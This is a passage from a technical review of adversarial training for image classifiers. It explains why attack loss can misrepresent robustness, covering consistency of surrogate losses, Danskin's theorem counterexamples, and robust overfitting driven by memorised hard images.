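These results also give a rough measure of how often cross-entropy misses errors. With the same compute, attacks using cross-entropy found about two percentage points fewer errors than those using DLR on the ten-class datasets, and four to five points fewer on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes. The gap should widen with more classes if the wrong classes share the probability, because there are more ways to raise the loss without causing an error. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and part of DLR's advantage may come from better gradients.

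Comparisons between models depend less on how much cross-entropy overstates robustness than on whether it does so equally for each model. On CIFAR-10, Al-Najjar and Jelasity also attacked a larger network trained with the same method. Cross-entropy overstated its robust accuracy by 2.75 points relative to the targeted attack, compared with 2.99 for the smaller network, so both attacks ranked the two networks in the same order. On CIFAR-100, the overstatements for the two networks were also close, at 5.42 and 5.25 points.

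This suggests that the mismatch between cross-entropy and error is similar for similar models. The models in the step-size experiment of Wang, Ma and colleagues shared an architecture and a loss function, so the mismatch probably explains only a small part of their differences in robustness. It is more likely to distort comparisons between different training methods, as with the reweighting method that was more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but less robust under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

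Margins can also show how robustness changes with attack strength. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tracks how the margin falls as the perturbation limit grows, using quantities that a short attack already produces. This could help identify models that look robust at one limit but fail at a slightly larger one, although margin sizes still depend on the scale of the logits.

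### Does minimising the loss minimise the error?

Suppose the attack is perfect, the data are unlimited and the classifier can represent any function. Training could then bring the worst-case loss as close to its minimum as we like, and we would hope the robust error also approached its minimum. The loss is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if this happens for every sequence of classifiers whose worst-case loss approaches its minimum.

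Without an attacker, most common losses are consistent. Any convex loss, meaning one whose graph never curves downwards, is consistent if it slopes downwards at a score of zero, as the logistic and hinge losses do. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution when there is an attacker.

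Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) adapt their proof into a short example in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Two classes are both uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. The classifier predicts one class for positive scores and the other for scores of zero or below. A score of zero everywhere puts all points in one class, so the robust error is 50%, the lowest possible. The logistic loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, which is also the lowest possible.

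Now let the score be 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can always move a point to where the model misclassifies it, so the robust error is 100%. But the scores are so close to zero that the worst-case loss is only 0.698. Shrinking both scores towards zero brings the loss as close to 0.693 as we like, while the error stays at 100%.

Frank and Niles-Weed also proved exactly which losses avoid this problem. For a loss $\phi$ that depends on the score in favour of the correct class, the condition is:

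$$\inf_\alpha\; \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha) \;<\; \phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss on an input that is equally likely to belong to either class. The condition requires this to be lower than the loss at a score of zero, so that favoring one class gives a lower average loss than favoring neither. No convex loss satisfies it, because the average of a convex loss at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero. The $\rho$-margin loss does satisfy it. It is 1 for scores of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a score of $\rho$, and stays there. On an evenly split input, a score of $\rho$ gives an average loss of 0.5, compared with 1 at a score of zero.

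Two earlier papers reached negative results using a different definition of error. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) showed in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss passes a pointwise version of the test for linear models. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data, which appears to contradict the result for the $\rho$-margin loss. Meunier and colleagues point out that both papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for either class. Under that definition, convex losses fail even without an attacker. The earlier papers also studied restricted families of models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

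Meunier and colleagues proved that convex losses are still consistent for any distribution where some classifier has zero robust error, as when the two classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. CIFAR-10 may nearly meet this condition, since a change of 8/255 per pixel seldom makes one object look like another to a person. If so, the negative theorem has little bearing on the usual benchmark.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss is consistent if and only if the most robust classifier is unique, ignoring differences that don't affect the robust error. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 4 units apart, it is unique when the attacker can move a point by less than 2 units. With a stronger attacker, the most robust classifier predicts the same class for every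 input, and either class works equally well. The trained classifier can then give scores near zero without settling on either class, as in the example with the ball.

Even when a loss is consistent, a nearly minimal loss may not mean a nearly minimal error. Frank (2025) bounds how far the robust error can be above its minimum. When zero robust error is possible, a logistic loss within 0.01 of its minimum means a robust error of at most 1.4%. In another of the paper's examples, each input has a 75% chance of belonging to its more likely class, and the attacker can't move inputs between the region where one class is more likely and the region where the other is. For the same excess loss of 0.01, the bound then allows the robust error to be up to 20 percentage points above its minimum, although the bound may be looser than necessary.

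These theorems describe what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, and they cover only two classes. They don't directly address two networks that stop training at the same loss. Even a consistent loss can give the same value to models with very different robustness. For example, under the $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho = 1$, a model with a worst-case score of 0.5 on every input has an average loss of 0.5 and no errors. A model with a worst-case score of 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half has the same average loss, but its robust error is 50%.

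## How equal losses can lead to different trained models

An attack affects training through the direction in which its perturbation moves the weights. Two attacks can reach the same loss on an image with different perturbations and so move the weights in different directions. This is probably common, because Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks of similar height in the loss around a single image.

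### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, is the usual reason for expecting a weight update at one adversarial example to lower the worst-case loss on the image, $\varphi(\theta) = \max_\delta L(\theta,\delta)$. In full, it gives the rate at which $\varphi$ changes when the weights start to move in a direction $d$:

$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta^*\in S(\theta)} \langle d,\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)\rangle$$

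Here $S(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that reaches the highest loss. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and that the weight gradient exists and varies continuously. If only one perturbation reaches the highest loss, the weight gradient at that perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the worst-case loss.

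An appendix to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* includes a corollary that a small step against the loss gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. Researchers often use this corollary to justify adversarial training, but Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that it is false by giving a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

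Cevher (2023) gives a short counterexample in a *Mathematics of Data* lecture. The model has one weight $\theta$, the perturbation $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta\delta$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every perturbation gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 1, so a gradient descent step makes $\theta$ negative and raises the worst-case loss.

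The corollary fails because directional derivatives are one-sided. Moving the weights along the loss gradient at one maximiser always raises the worst-case loss, because it raises the loss at that perturbation. Moving them the other way lowers the loss at that perturbation but may raise it at another where it was equally high.

### Two tied peaks

In Cevher's example, the weight is already at its best value, so no step could have helped. The same problem can occur when improvement is possible. Suppose an image has a loss of 1.0 under each of two perturbations, A and B, with weight gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The table shows how a step of 0.1 against various gradients affects the losses, if they change linearly.

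| Gradient used | Change in weights | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only: (1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| B only: (−1, 1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Equal mix: (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.05) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 60% A, 40% B: (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.02, −0.04) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Stepping against either gradient alone raises the worst-case loss. A smaller learning rate doesn't fix this, because a step of 0.01 against A's gradient still raises the worst-case loss by 0.01. The 60:40 mix works because it is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, and the worst-case loss falls fastest in the opposite direction.

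A tie is harmless if the gradients point in roughly the same direction. If B's gradient were (1, 1), a step against A's gradient would lower both losses by 0.1. But when the gradients are more than 90° apart, a small step against A's gradient raises B's loss.

Exact ties may be rare, but near ties have the same effect. In this example, a step of 0.1 against A's gradient raises the worst-case loss whenever B starts less than 0.1 below A. Training also tends to create near ties, because it lowers the highest peak until another is as high.

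The lasting effect depends on which peaks the attack finds afterwards. If it always finds the higher peak, five updates use A, B, A, B and A, and the worst-case loss goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and finally 0.9. Five steps along the best mix would also end at 0.9, so the occasional bad step does no lasting harm. But if the attack finds A every time, the loss in the training log falls to 0.5 while the loss at B rises to 1.5, so the log looks better for this run even though its worst-case loss is higher.

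### Training on several perturbations at once

Latorre and colleagues' alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds several adversarial examples for the same data and combines their weight gradients. Raina and colleagues describe a version for text classifiers. They explain that DDi uses a finite set of examples to approximate the infinite set of possible maximisers, then searches for the best weighted average of the gradients.

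Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gave better update directions than PGD on a synthetic problem. On CIFAR-10, they found that DDi made training more stable and that robustness rose faster early on. The early gain was for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from each batch. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still performed better, which they say current theory can't explain.

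This limits what practitioners can learn from the counterexample, because ReLUs and batch normalisation are standard in image classifiers. Cevher says in the lecture that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice. The alternating example suggests a possible reason. PGD usually starts from a new random point each time it attacks an image, so over many epochs it may visit enough different peaks to keep them all low.

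If so, the attack settings could matter because they affect the variety of peaks the attack reaches. Attacks with two different settings might reach peaks of the same height, and so record the same loss, while one consistently misses peaks that the other reaches. This would fit the step-size result of Wang and colleagues, but it is only a conjecture.

### Attacks that stop short

Even without a tie, the weight update can be wrong if the attack stops before it reaches a maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) covers a version of Danskin's theorem for networks that are not differentiable everywhere. The theorem requires at least one optimal perturbation. At a perturbation that isn't optimal, the weight gradient can be zero even though the worst-case loss could still fall, and training then stalls.

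For example, if the loss is $\theta\delta$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = 1$, and the gradient there correctly moves the weight towards zero. An attack that starts at $\delta = -1$ and takes steps of 0.25 needs eight steps to get there. If it stops after four, $\delta = 0$, so the weight gradient is zero and the update does nothing. If it stops after three, $\delta = -0.25$, and the update moves the weight further from zero, which raises the worst-case loss.

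Random starts make this much less serious. With three steps of 0.25 from a random point, the attack ends at 0.61 on average, so the average update has the right direction but is too small. Only one start in eight produces an update in the wrong direction.

Attacks that stop short of the maximum loss would affect Wang and colleagues' $\epsilon/8$ model more than their other models, if it really trained with ten steps. Their convergence theorem allows for such attacks, but it assumes that the loss has a single peak, which rules out ties for the maximum.

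### Which solution training selects

Even a perfect attack leaves many sets of weights with the same worst-case loss. The tendency of a training algorithm to favour some of them over others is its implicit bias. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study this bias in a linear classifier. "Step size" here means the size of the weight update, also called the learning rate, and not the step size of the attack. For a linear model, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so the attack takes no steps at all. With weights $w$, labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and a per-feature limit $c$, the worst-case loss is:

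$$\sum_i \ln\big(1+e^{-y_i\, x_i\cdot w \,+\, c\|w\|_1}\big)$$

If each update uses the whole dataset, the learning rate is constant, and some linear classifier gets every training input right under every allowed perturbation, then the direction of the weights provably converges to the one with the largest robust margin. The robust margin is the smallest distance between the decision boundary and any perturbed training input. Earlier proofs covered only extremely small learning rates.

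One of their datasets has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and the attack can change each feature by up to 0.25. Ordinary training turns the weights towards the direction (2, 1). Adversarial training turns them towards (1, 0), which ignores the second feature, because the attack can reduce that feature to zero on the first input.

The same dataset shows that equal worst-case losses don't guarantee equal robustness. Classifiers with weights (10, 0) and (8.4, 4.2) both have a total worst-case loss of about 0.16. For a new input (0.5, −0.3) with label +1, the attack can lower the first classifier's score only to 2.5, so the prediction stays correct. It can lower the second classifier's score from 2.94 to −0.21, which makes the prediction wrong. The training loss is the true maximum for both classifiers, so a stronger attack on the training data would not reveal this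 difference.

Training can take a long time to settle on one such solution. In the theorem, the error remaining in the direction after $t$ updates is proportional to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and Feng and Paudice prove that this rate can't be improved. The ratio is 0.24 after 10,000 updates and still 0.19 after a million. Over the same period, the bound on the loss falls about a hundredfold, since it is roughly proportional to $1/t$. Two runs could therefore both have very low losses while their weights still point in noticeably different directions. But the final direction is the same for every constant learning rate, so the theory allows for such differences only between runs that haven't converged.

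### Loss and sharpness with large weight updates

In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large learning rate can make the loss fluctuate at first, but eventually the loss only falls. Feng and Paudice prove that in adversarial training, the loss may never reach that point. For any limit $c$ below 2 and any number of updates $T$ above $64/c$, they construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss after $T$ updates is above a fixed constant, whatever the learning rate. If training continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

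The cause is closely related to tied maxima. When a weight is exactly zero, the attack can move that feature up or down without changing the loss, so these perturbations tie. When a weight is near zero, one update can carry it past zero and the next can carry it back. The dataset has a single input with one large feature and $16T^4$ tiny ones, where $T$ is the number of updates, so 100 updates require 1.6 billion tiny features. The combined effect of the oscillating weights outweighs the progress on the large feature. The construction is extreme, but it shows that attack loss can rise even when the attack has no fault.

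They also measured sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights in the direction where it curves most, with the adversarial examples held fixed. In ordinary training with whole-dataset updates, sharpness usually rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and hovers there. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated while declining over the long term to well below $2/\eta$. This happened in four kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error and whole-dataset updates. When they replaced the attack with small random perturbations, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, so changing the inputs at every update was not enough to cause the decline.

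Feng and Paudice's simplified model gives a reason for caution about using sharpness to tell apart models with equal attack loss. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $b(a+z)$ for an input $z$, with a correct answer of zero at $z=0$. They prove that, for small learning rates and a particular kind of starting point, adversarial training ends at low sharpness. But every solution with $b = 0$ has a worst-case loss of zero and a sharpness of $(|a|+c)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. These solutions all predict zero for every input, so they are equally robust despite their different sharpness.

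### Exact learning curves in high dimensions

Practical training updates the weights from small random batches. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses a version in which each update uses one new example. It studies single-index models, whose output depends on one weighted sum of the input features, on data from two bell-shaped clusters. The attack limits the total length of the perturbation, and the training algorithm finds the worst perturbation exactly. As the number of features grows, the worst-case loss follows a predictable curve, which Sabelli derives from a system of differential equations.

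For squared error, the worst-case loss on one example has a simple form, where $r$ is the prediction error on the clean input:

$$\tfrac12\big(|r|+\epsilon\|w\|_2\big)^2$$

The attack thus adds a penalty for long weight vectors. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, a model with an error of 1 and weights of length 2 has a loss of 2, and so does a model with an error of 1.5 and weights of length 1. At $\epsilon = 1$, the first model's loss is 4.5 and the second's is 3.125. Two models with equal losses at the training limit can therefore have different losses under a larger attack.

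For squared error and a single cluster, Sabelli shows that when training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. The training process determines the strength of the penalty. Sabelli recovers an earlier result by letting the learning rate shrink to zero, which suggests that the selected solution can depend on the learning rate, unlike in Feng and Paudice's linear classifier. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the worst-case loss, although a constant rate can guarantee such progress in ordinary least squares without noise.

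The analysis avoids the problem Latorre and colleagues identified. It follows training only until Danskin's theorem first fails, and it requires nonzero starting weights because all perturbations give the same loss when the weights are zero.

### Do these mechanisms explain the differences between PGD settings?

Nobody appears to have tested this. Latorre and colleagues compared PGD training with a different update rule, not one PGD setting with another. The 2026 theorems assume an exact attack, so they don't cover the effects of changing an attack's step size or number of steps. Feng and Paudice's network experiments use approximate attacks, but they vary the learning rate and track sharpness rather than robust accuracy.

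The tied-peaks explanation would be fairly easy to test on checkpoints of the $\epsilon/4$ and $\epsilon/8$ models from different stages of training. Researchers could find several strong perturbations for each training image, measure the angles between their weight gradients, and use a strong attack to check how often an ordinary update raises the worst-case loss. If the gradients mostly agreed, tied peaks could not explain the gap in robustness. If they often conflicted, and the $\epsilon/8$ attack kept returning to the same few peaks, researchers could then retrain with those settings but combine the gradients from several peaks in each update.

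## When training loss falls and test robustness falls with it

Attack loss can also be misleading within a single training run, where the attack, network and data stay the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255. They divided the learning rate by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Soon after the first cut, the model misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end of training, that share had risen to 51.4%, even though the attack loss on the training images had kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

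Choosing the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest training loss would therefore have given a model 8.2 points less robust than an earlier one from the same run. Rice and colleagues saw the same reversal at every network width they tried. The checkpoint with the lowest robust error on test images always had a higher robust error on training images than the final model.

In robust overfitting, the training attack still works, but as training continues it succeeds less often on the training images and more often on new ones. A stronger attack on the training images would therefore not have exposed the problem, although it does expose catastrophic overfitting. Clean test error did not reveal the problem either, since it fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

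### How widespread the effect is

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on all four datasets they tested. The table gives the robust test error under PGD, in per cent. The final figure is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Lowest error | Final error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
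| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least reliable. It comes from continuing to train a published model, and the error varied a lot between the last few epochs. Clean error also rose from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model was getting worse in general, not only under attack.

The effect persisted on CIFAR-10 when the training method changed. Robust error rose by 5.6 points with TRADES and by 6.1 points with single-step FGSM training. The rise was smaller, at 2.7 points, when the attack limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

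On CIFAR-10, test robustness began to fall soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Lowering the rate more gradually only smoothed the error curve, and the best checkpoint was worse than with a sudden cut. On SVHN, where training started at a lower rate, overfitting began before any cut.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint. Rice and colleagues showed that PGD training could then match TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement on it. PGD training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% that the TRADES paper had reported for the same architecture and 20-step attack. The TRADES result also depended on an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

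"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains from newer algorithms. Its detailed comparison is with TRADES, so the broader claim is less well supported, but the result shows how easily a comparison can go wrong if only one method stops early.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error uses the test set to select the model, which makes the result look slightly too good. Holding out some training images and stopping according to the robust error on those avoids this. In a ResNet-18 run with 1,000 held-out images, the checkpoint chosen this way had a test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the best checkpoint's 46.7%. An error measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a decline in robustness of several points, and using the same images at every epoch cancels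 some of the noise.

Other common remedies did less well on the same network. Masking out part of each training image gave a final error of 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. Adding unlabelled images, with labels supplied by another classifier, gave 47.1% on average at the end of training, but the error fluctuated widely between epochs, and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. This was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and it did so only when combined with early stopping.

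Researchers still attack held-out images during training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs PGD on a validation set at every epoch, records both the accuracy and the loss, and uses this set for early stopping.

### Test loss and test error

Accuracy and loss on held-out images sometimes give different stopping points. Rice and colleagues describe robust overfitting as a rise in robust test loss, but they report robust test error in their tables. Test loss can rise while the error stays the same, because a model that grows more confident has a much higher loss on the images it misclassifies.

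A two-class model that classifies 80% of attacked test images correctly, and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of 0.54. Doubling its logits raises that loss to 0.89 without changing any prediction.

A rise in test loss can therefore overstate the drop in robustness. A rise in test error is more direct evidence of that drop, and test error rose in every experiment by Rice and colleagues that the table lists.

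### Removing training images by their loss

To find which training images are responsible for robust overfitting, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255. The models trained at small limits showed no robust overfitting, and most training images had a low attack loss. At large limits, the models overfit severely and the losses were spread over a wide range.

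The overfitting might have come from the large-loss images, since they were rare in the runs that didn't overfit. Or it might have come from the small-loss images, since a strong attack should have produced large losses on them.

Yu and colleagues tested both ideas at 8/255 by leaving images out of the weight updates according to their current loss. The model still clearly overfitted when they left out the large-loss images, but the overfitting disappeared when they left out the small-loss ones. They found the same pattern on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with a larger network, and with a limit on the total length of the perturbation.

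They then divided the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. They argue that as the network becomes more robust during training, the attack on some images becomes too weak to be useful for training, and fitting these images further does harm.

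But the two removals weren't equivalent. Yu and colleagues removed small-loss images from the start of training but large-loss images only from around epoch 100, to keep the optimisation stable. More importantly, if an image drops out whenever its loss falls below a threshold, training can never push any image's loss far below that threshold, much like early stopping applied to each image separately. The experiment is good evidence that overfitting requires very low losses on the training images, but it doesn't show that the removed images were themselves harmful.

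### Keeping the loss above a minimum

Leaving out small-loss images also reduces the training data, so Yu and colleagues proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training, which keeps these images and raises any loss that falls below a threshold. The threshold is 1.5 on CIFAR-10, so the method raises the loss of any image whose correct class has a probability above 22%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. The "small-loss" images therefore include many that the model is far from certain about.

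One version multiplies the loss of each small-loss image by whatever factor brings it up to the threshold. An image with a loss of 0.15 gets a factor of ten, which also makes its weight gradient ten times larger. The other version first shifts the network's weights slightly to raise the loss on the small-loss images, then computes the update at the shifted weights.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation is an earlier method that shifts the weights to raise the loss on all images, not just those with a small loss.

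| Training | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Minimum loss, scaled | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Minimum loss, shifted weights | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 |

The scaled version has almost no gap between its best and last checkpoints, and under 20-step PGD it looks far better than standard training. Under AutoAttack, however, its best checkpoint is about 20 points worse, so the small gap doesn't show that the model is robust. Yu and colleagues attribute the AutoAttack result to a known weakness of loss scaling, which makes models sensitive to attacks that rescale the logits. They say they designed this version only to test their explanation.

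The version that shifts the weights nearly eliminates the decline in robustness under AutoAttack. But most of this benefit doesn't depend on singling out small-loss images. Shifting the weights for all images reduces the decline to 0.25 points, and the selective version is only 0.6 points more robust at the end of training. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that small-loss images cause the decline.

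### Memorised labels

Other researchers blame the images that are hardest to fit. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) first tested how much a network can memorise under attack. They used TRADES to train a wide network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy on those training images, even under ten-step PGD. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge on random labels, but succeeded when they started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the attack loss.

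Random labels contain no information that helps classify new images, so a model trained on them should do no better than chance on the test set. Training on random labels is the extreme case of the mismatch between training loss and robustness.

Dong and colleagues argue that, with real labels, the harm comes from images near the decision boundary. The usual label gives one class a probability of 100%, even when the attacked image is ambiguous. The network can match such a label only by memorising the image. Their remedy penalises overconfident predictions, and they report that it removes most of the overfitting on several datasets.

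### Training on the hardest and easiest images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their attack loss averaged over all epochs. The easiest images looked typical of their class, while the hardest were unusual, ambiguous or even mislabelled. They trained ResNet-18 models against PGD at 8/255, each on 10,000 of these images. The model trained on random images overfit, but the one trained on the easiest images didn't. The model trained on the hardest images had almost no robustness on the test set, even with other optimisers or enough epochs to fit the training images.

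When a model was trained on the full dataset, the loss on the easiest tenth of the images fell first. The loss on the harder images fell mostly late in training, while robust test error rose. This timing is consistent with the idea that fitting hard images reduces test robustness, but it doesn't prove it, because other things also change after the learning rate falls.

Liu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem for two-class models with squared error. It gives a lower bound on the model's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. Leaving out constants and slowly varying factors, the bound is:

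$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\gamma\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $m$ the number of input features and $b$ the number of weights. $C$ is the average error on the attacked training images, $\sigma^2$ measures how noisy their labels are, and $h$ is the least that the attack can move the output on any training image. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.3 and $h^2$ is 0.1, reducing $C$ from 0.35 to 0.05 raises $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.35, which makes the bound about seven times as high. So fitting noisy labels more closely forces the output to change more steeply somewhere.

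The theorem shows how overfitting could arise, not that it must, because the steep change may not be near a test image. It also treats hard images as having noisy labels, which fits mislabelled images better than unusual but correctly labelled ones. As a check, Liu and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants of their trained networks and found them to be 39 times larger for the hardest images than for the easiest. But these estimates are upper bounds, so the true constants could differ by much less.

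Hard images can still help. When Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added harder ones in steps, the best checkpoint kept improving, but the models needed early stopping to benefit.

### Memorising images without learning from them

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that networks memorise hard images. They trained one model on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, again ranked by misclassifications during training. On those 5,000 images, the first model reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second got 0%. The contrast shows that the first model had learned the images individually, although the 0% is partly expected because these are the images that models misclassify most often.

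In another experiment, they replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones. Robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, whereas randomizing the labels of the 5,000 easiest images made it decline throughout training. The correct labels of the hardest images therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness.

With standard training, a model trained on only the 10,000 hardest images reached a clean accuracy of 77.60%, nearly the same as the 78.46% for the 10,000 easiest. With PGD training, the hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, which is below chance, compared with 39.56% for the easiest. The hardest images thus contain information that is useful for ordinary classification, but a network can't easily use it under attack.

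Removing the 10,000 hardest images partway through training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Removing the hard images also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, and removing more than about a fifth of the data made robustness worse again.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels. Label smoothing moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others, and their method smooths more for harder images. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% under a strong adaptive version of AutoAttack. Smoothing every image equally, with the same average amount, gave only 51.99%. This is a better control than standard training alone because it shows that the choice of which images to smooth more matters.

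On SVHN, the same method raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under the stronger attack rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Most of the gain under PGD came from the model becoming harder for PGD in particular to attack, so studies of overfitting should not rely on PGD alone.

### Do the findings conflict?

Yu and colleagues present their result as the opposite of Dong and colleagues' explanation. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because they measure difficulty in different ways and at different times.

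| Study | How it ranks images | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Attack loss at the current point in training | Leaves out small-loss images from the start, or large-loss images from about epoch 100 | Only leaving out small-loss images stops the overfitting |
| Liu and colleagues | Attack loss averaged over all epochs | Trains on the 10,000 easiest or hardest images from the start | No overfitting on the easiest; almost no test robustness on the hardest |
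| Lee and colleagues | Errors on clean images during training | Leaves out the 10,000 hardest images partway through | Robust accuracy rises by 1.6 points |

An image might have an attack loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100. Its average loss would be 1.75, so Liu and colleagues might well count it as hard. But after epoch 100 its loss would be below 1.5, so Yu and colleagues would count it as small-loss. If the network memorised it after the learning-rate cut, both groups would be blaming the same image for the fall in test robustness.

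Most of the harm comes from images whose loss became small after the cut, which supports this reading because images that were easy all along already had a small loss by then. None of the three studies reports how much its group of harmful images overlaps with the others', but anyone who logged each image's loss at every epoch could calculate it.

The results on removing large-loss images are harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues saw clear overfitting without them, while Lee and colleagues gained robustness by removing hard images at about the same stage. These results are compatible if hard images cause only part of the problem. A gain of 1.6 points is well short of the six to eight points usually lost to robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, so a model could gain that much and still overfit clearly. Moderately hard images could account for much of the rest, since Liu and colleagues' models also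 overfitted when trained with those images but without the hardest ones.

The two groups blame opposite kinds of image, but one remedy from each gives small-loss images more influence relative to the rest. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability that the model assigns to its correct class under attack, which reduces the influence of large-loss images. In a faster form of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. The scaled version of the minimum-loss method instead multiplies the gradients of small-loss images.

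The best explanation for the evidence is that the network memorises images it can't classify robustly in any more general way. The loss on these images is high for most of training but low by the end, so the final training loss doesn't distinguish them from images the network has properly learned.

### Images that are too hard for the network

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, define hard images as those a network can't learn even at its best. For each architecture, they trained 60 models with six methods and ten random seeds, and tested each model at its peak robustness. All 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack. The number was 8,979 for the smaller MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a much larger wide network, so whether an image is too hard to learn depends on the network.

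Their theory concerns a simple two-layer network that can't represent the robust feature in some of its training images. The network can reduce the loss on those images only by memorising their random noise, and eventually this noise outweighs the robust signal learned from the other images.

The theory also explains a puzzle about knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities of another model, its teacher, instead of from fixed labels. Lee and Chung found that a teacher taken from its best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting, while the same teacher taken from the end of its training made it worse. Even a very robust teacher can do harm if it is confident about images the student can't learn, because the student then has to memorise them, which it wouldn't have to do if the teacher were unsure about them.

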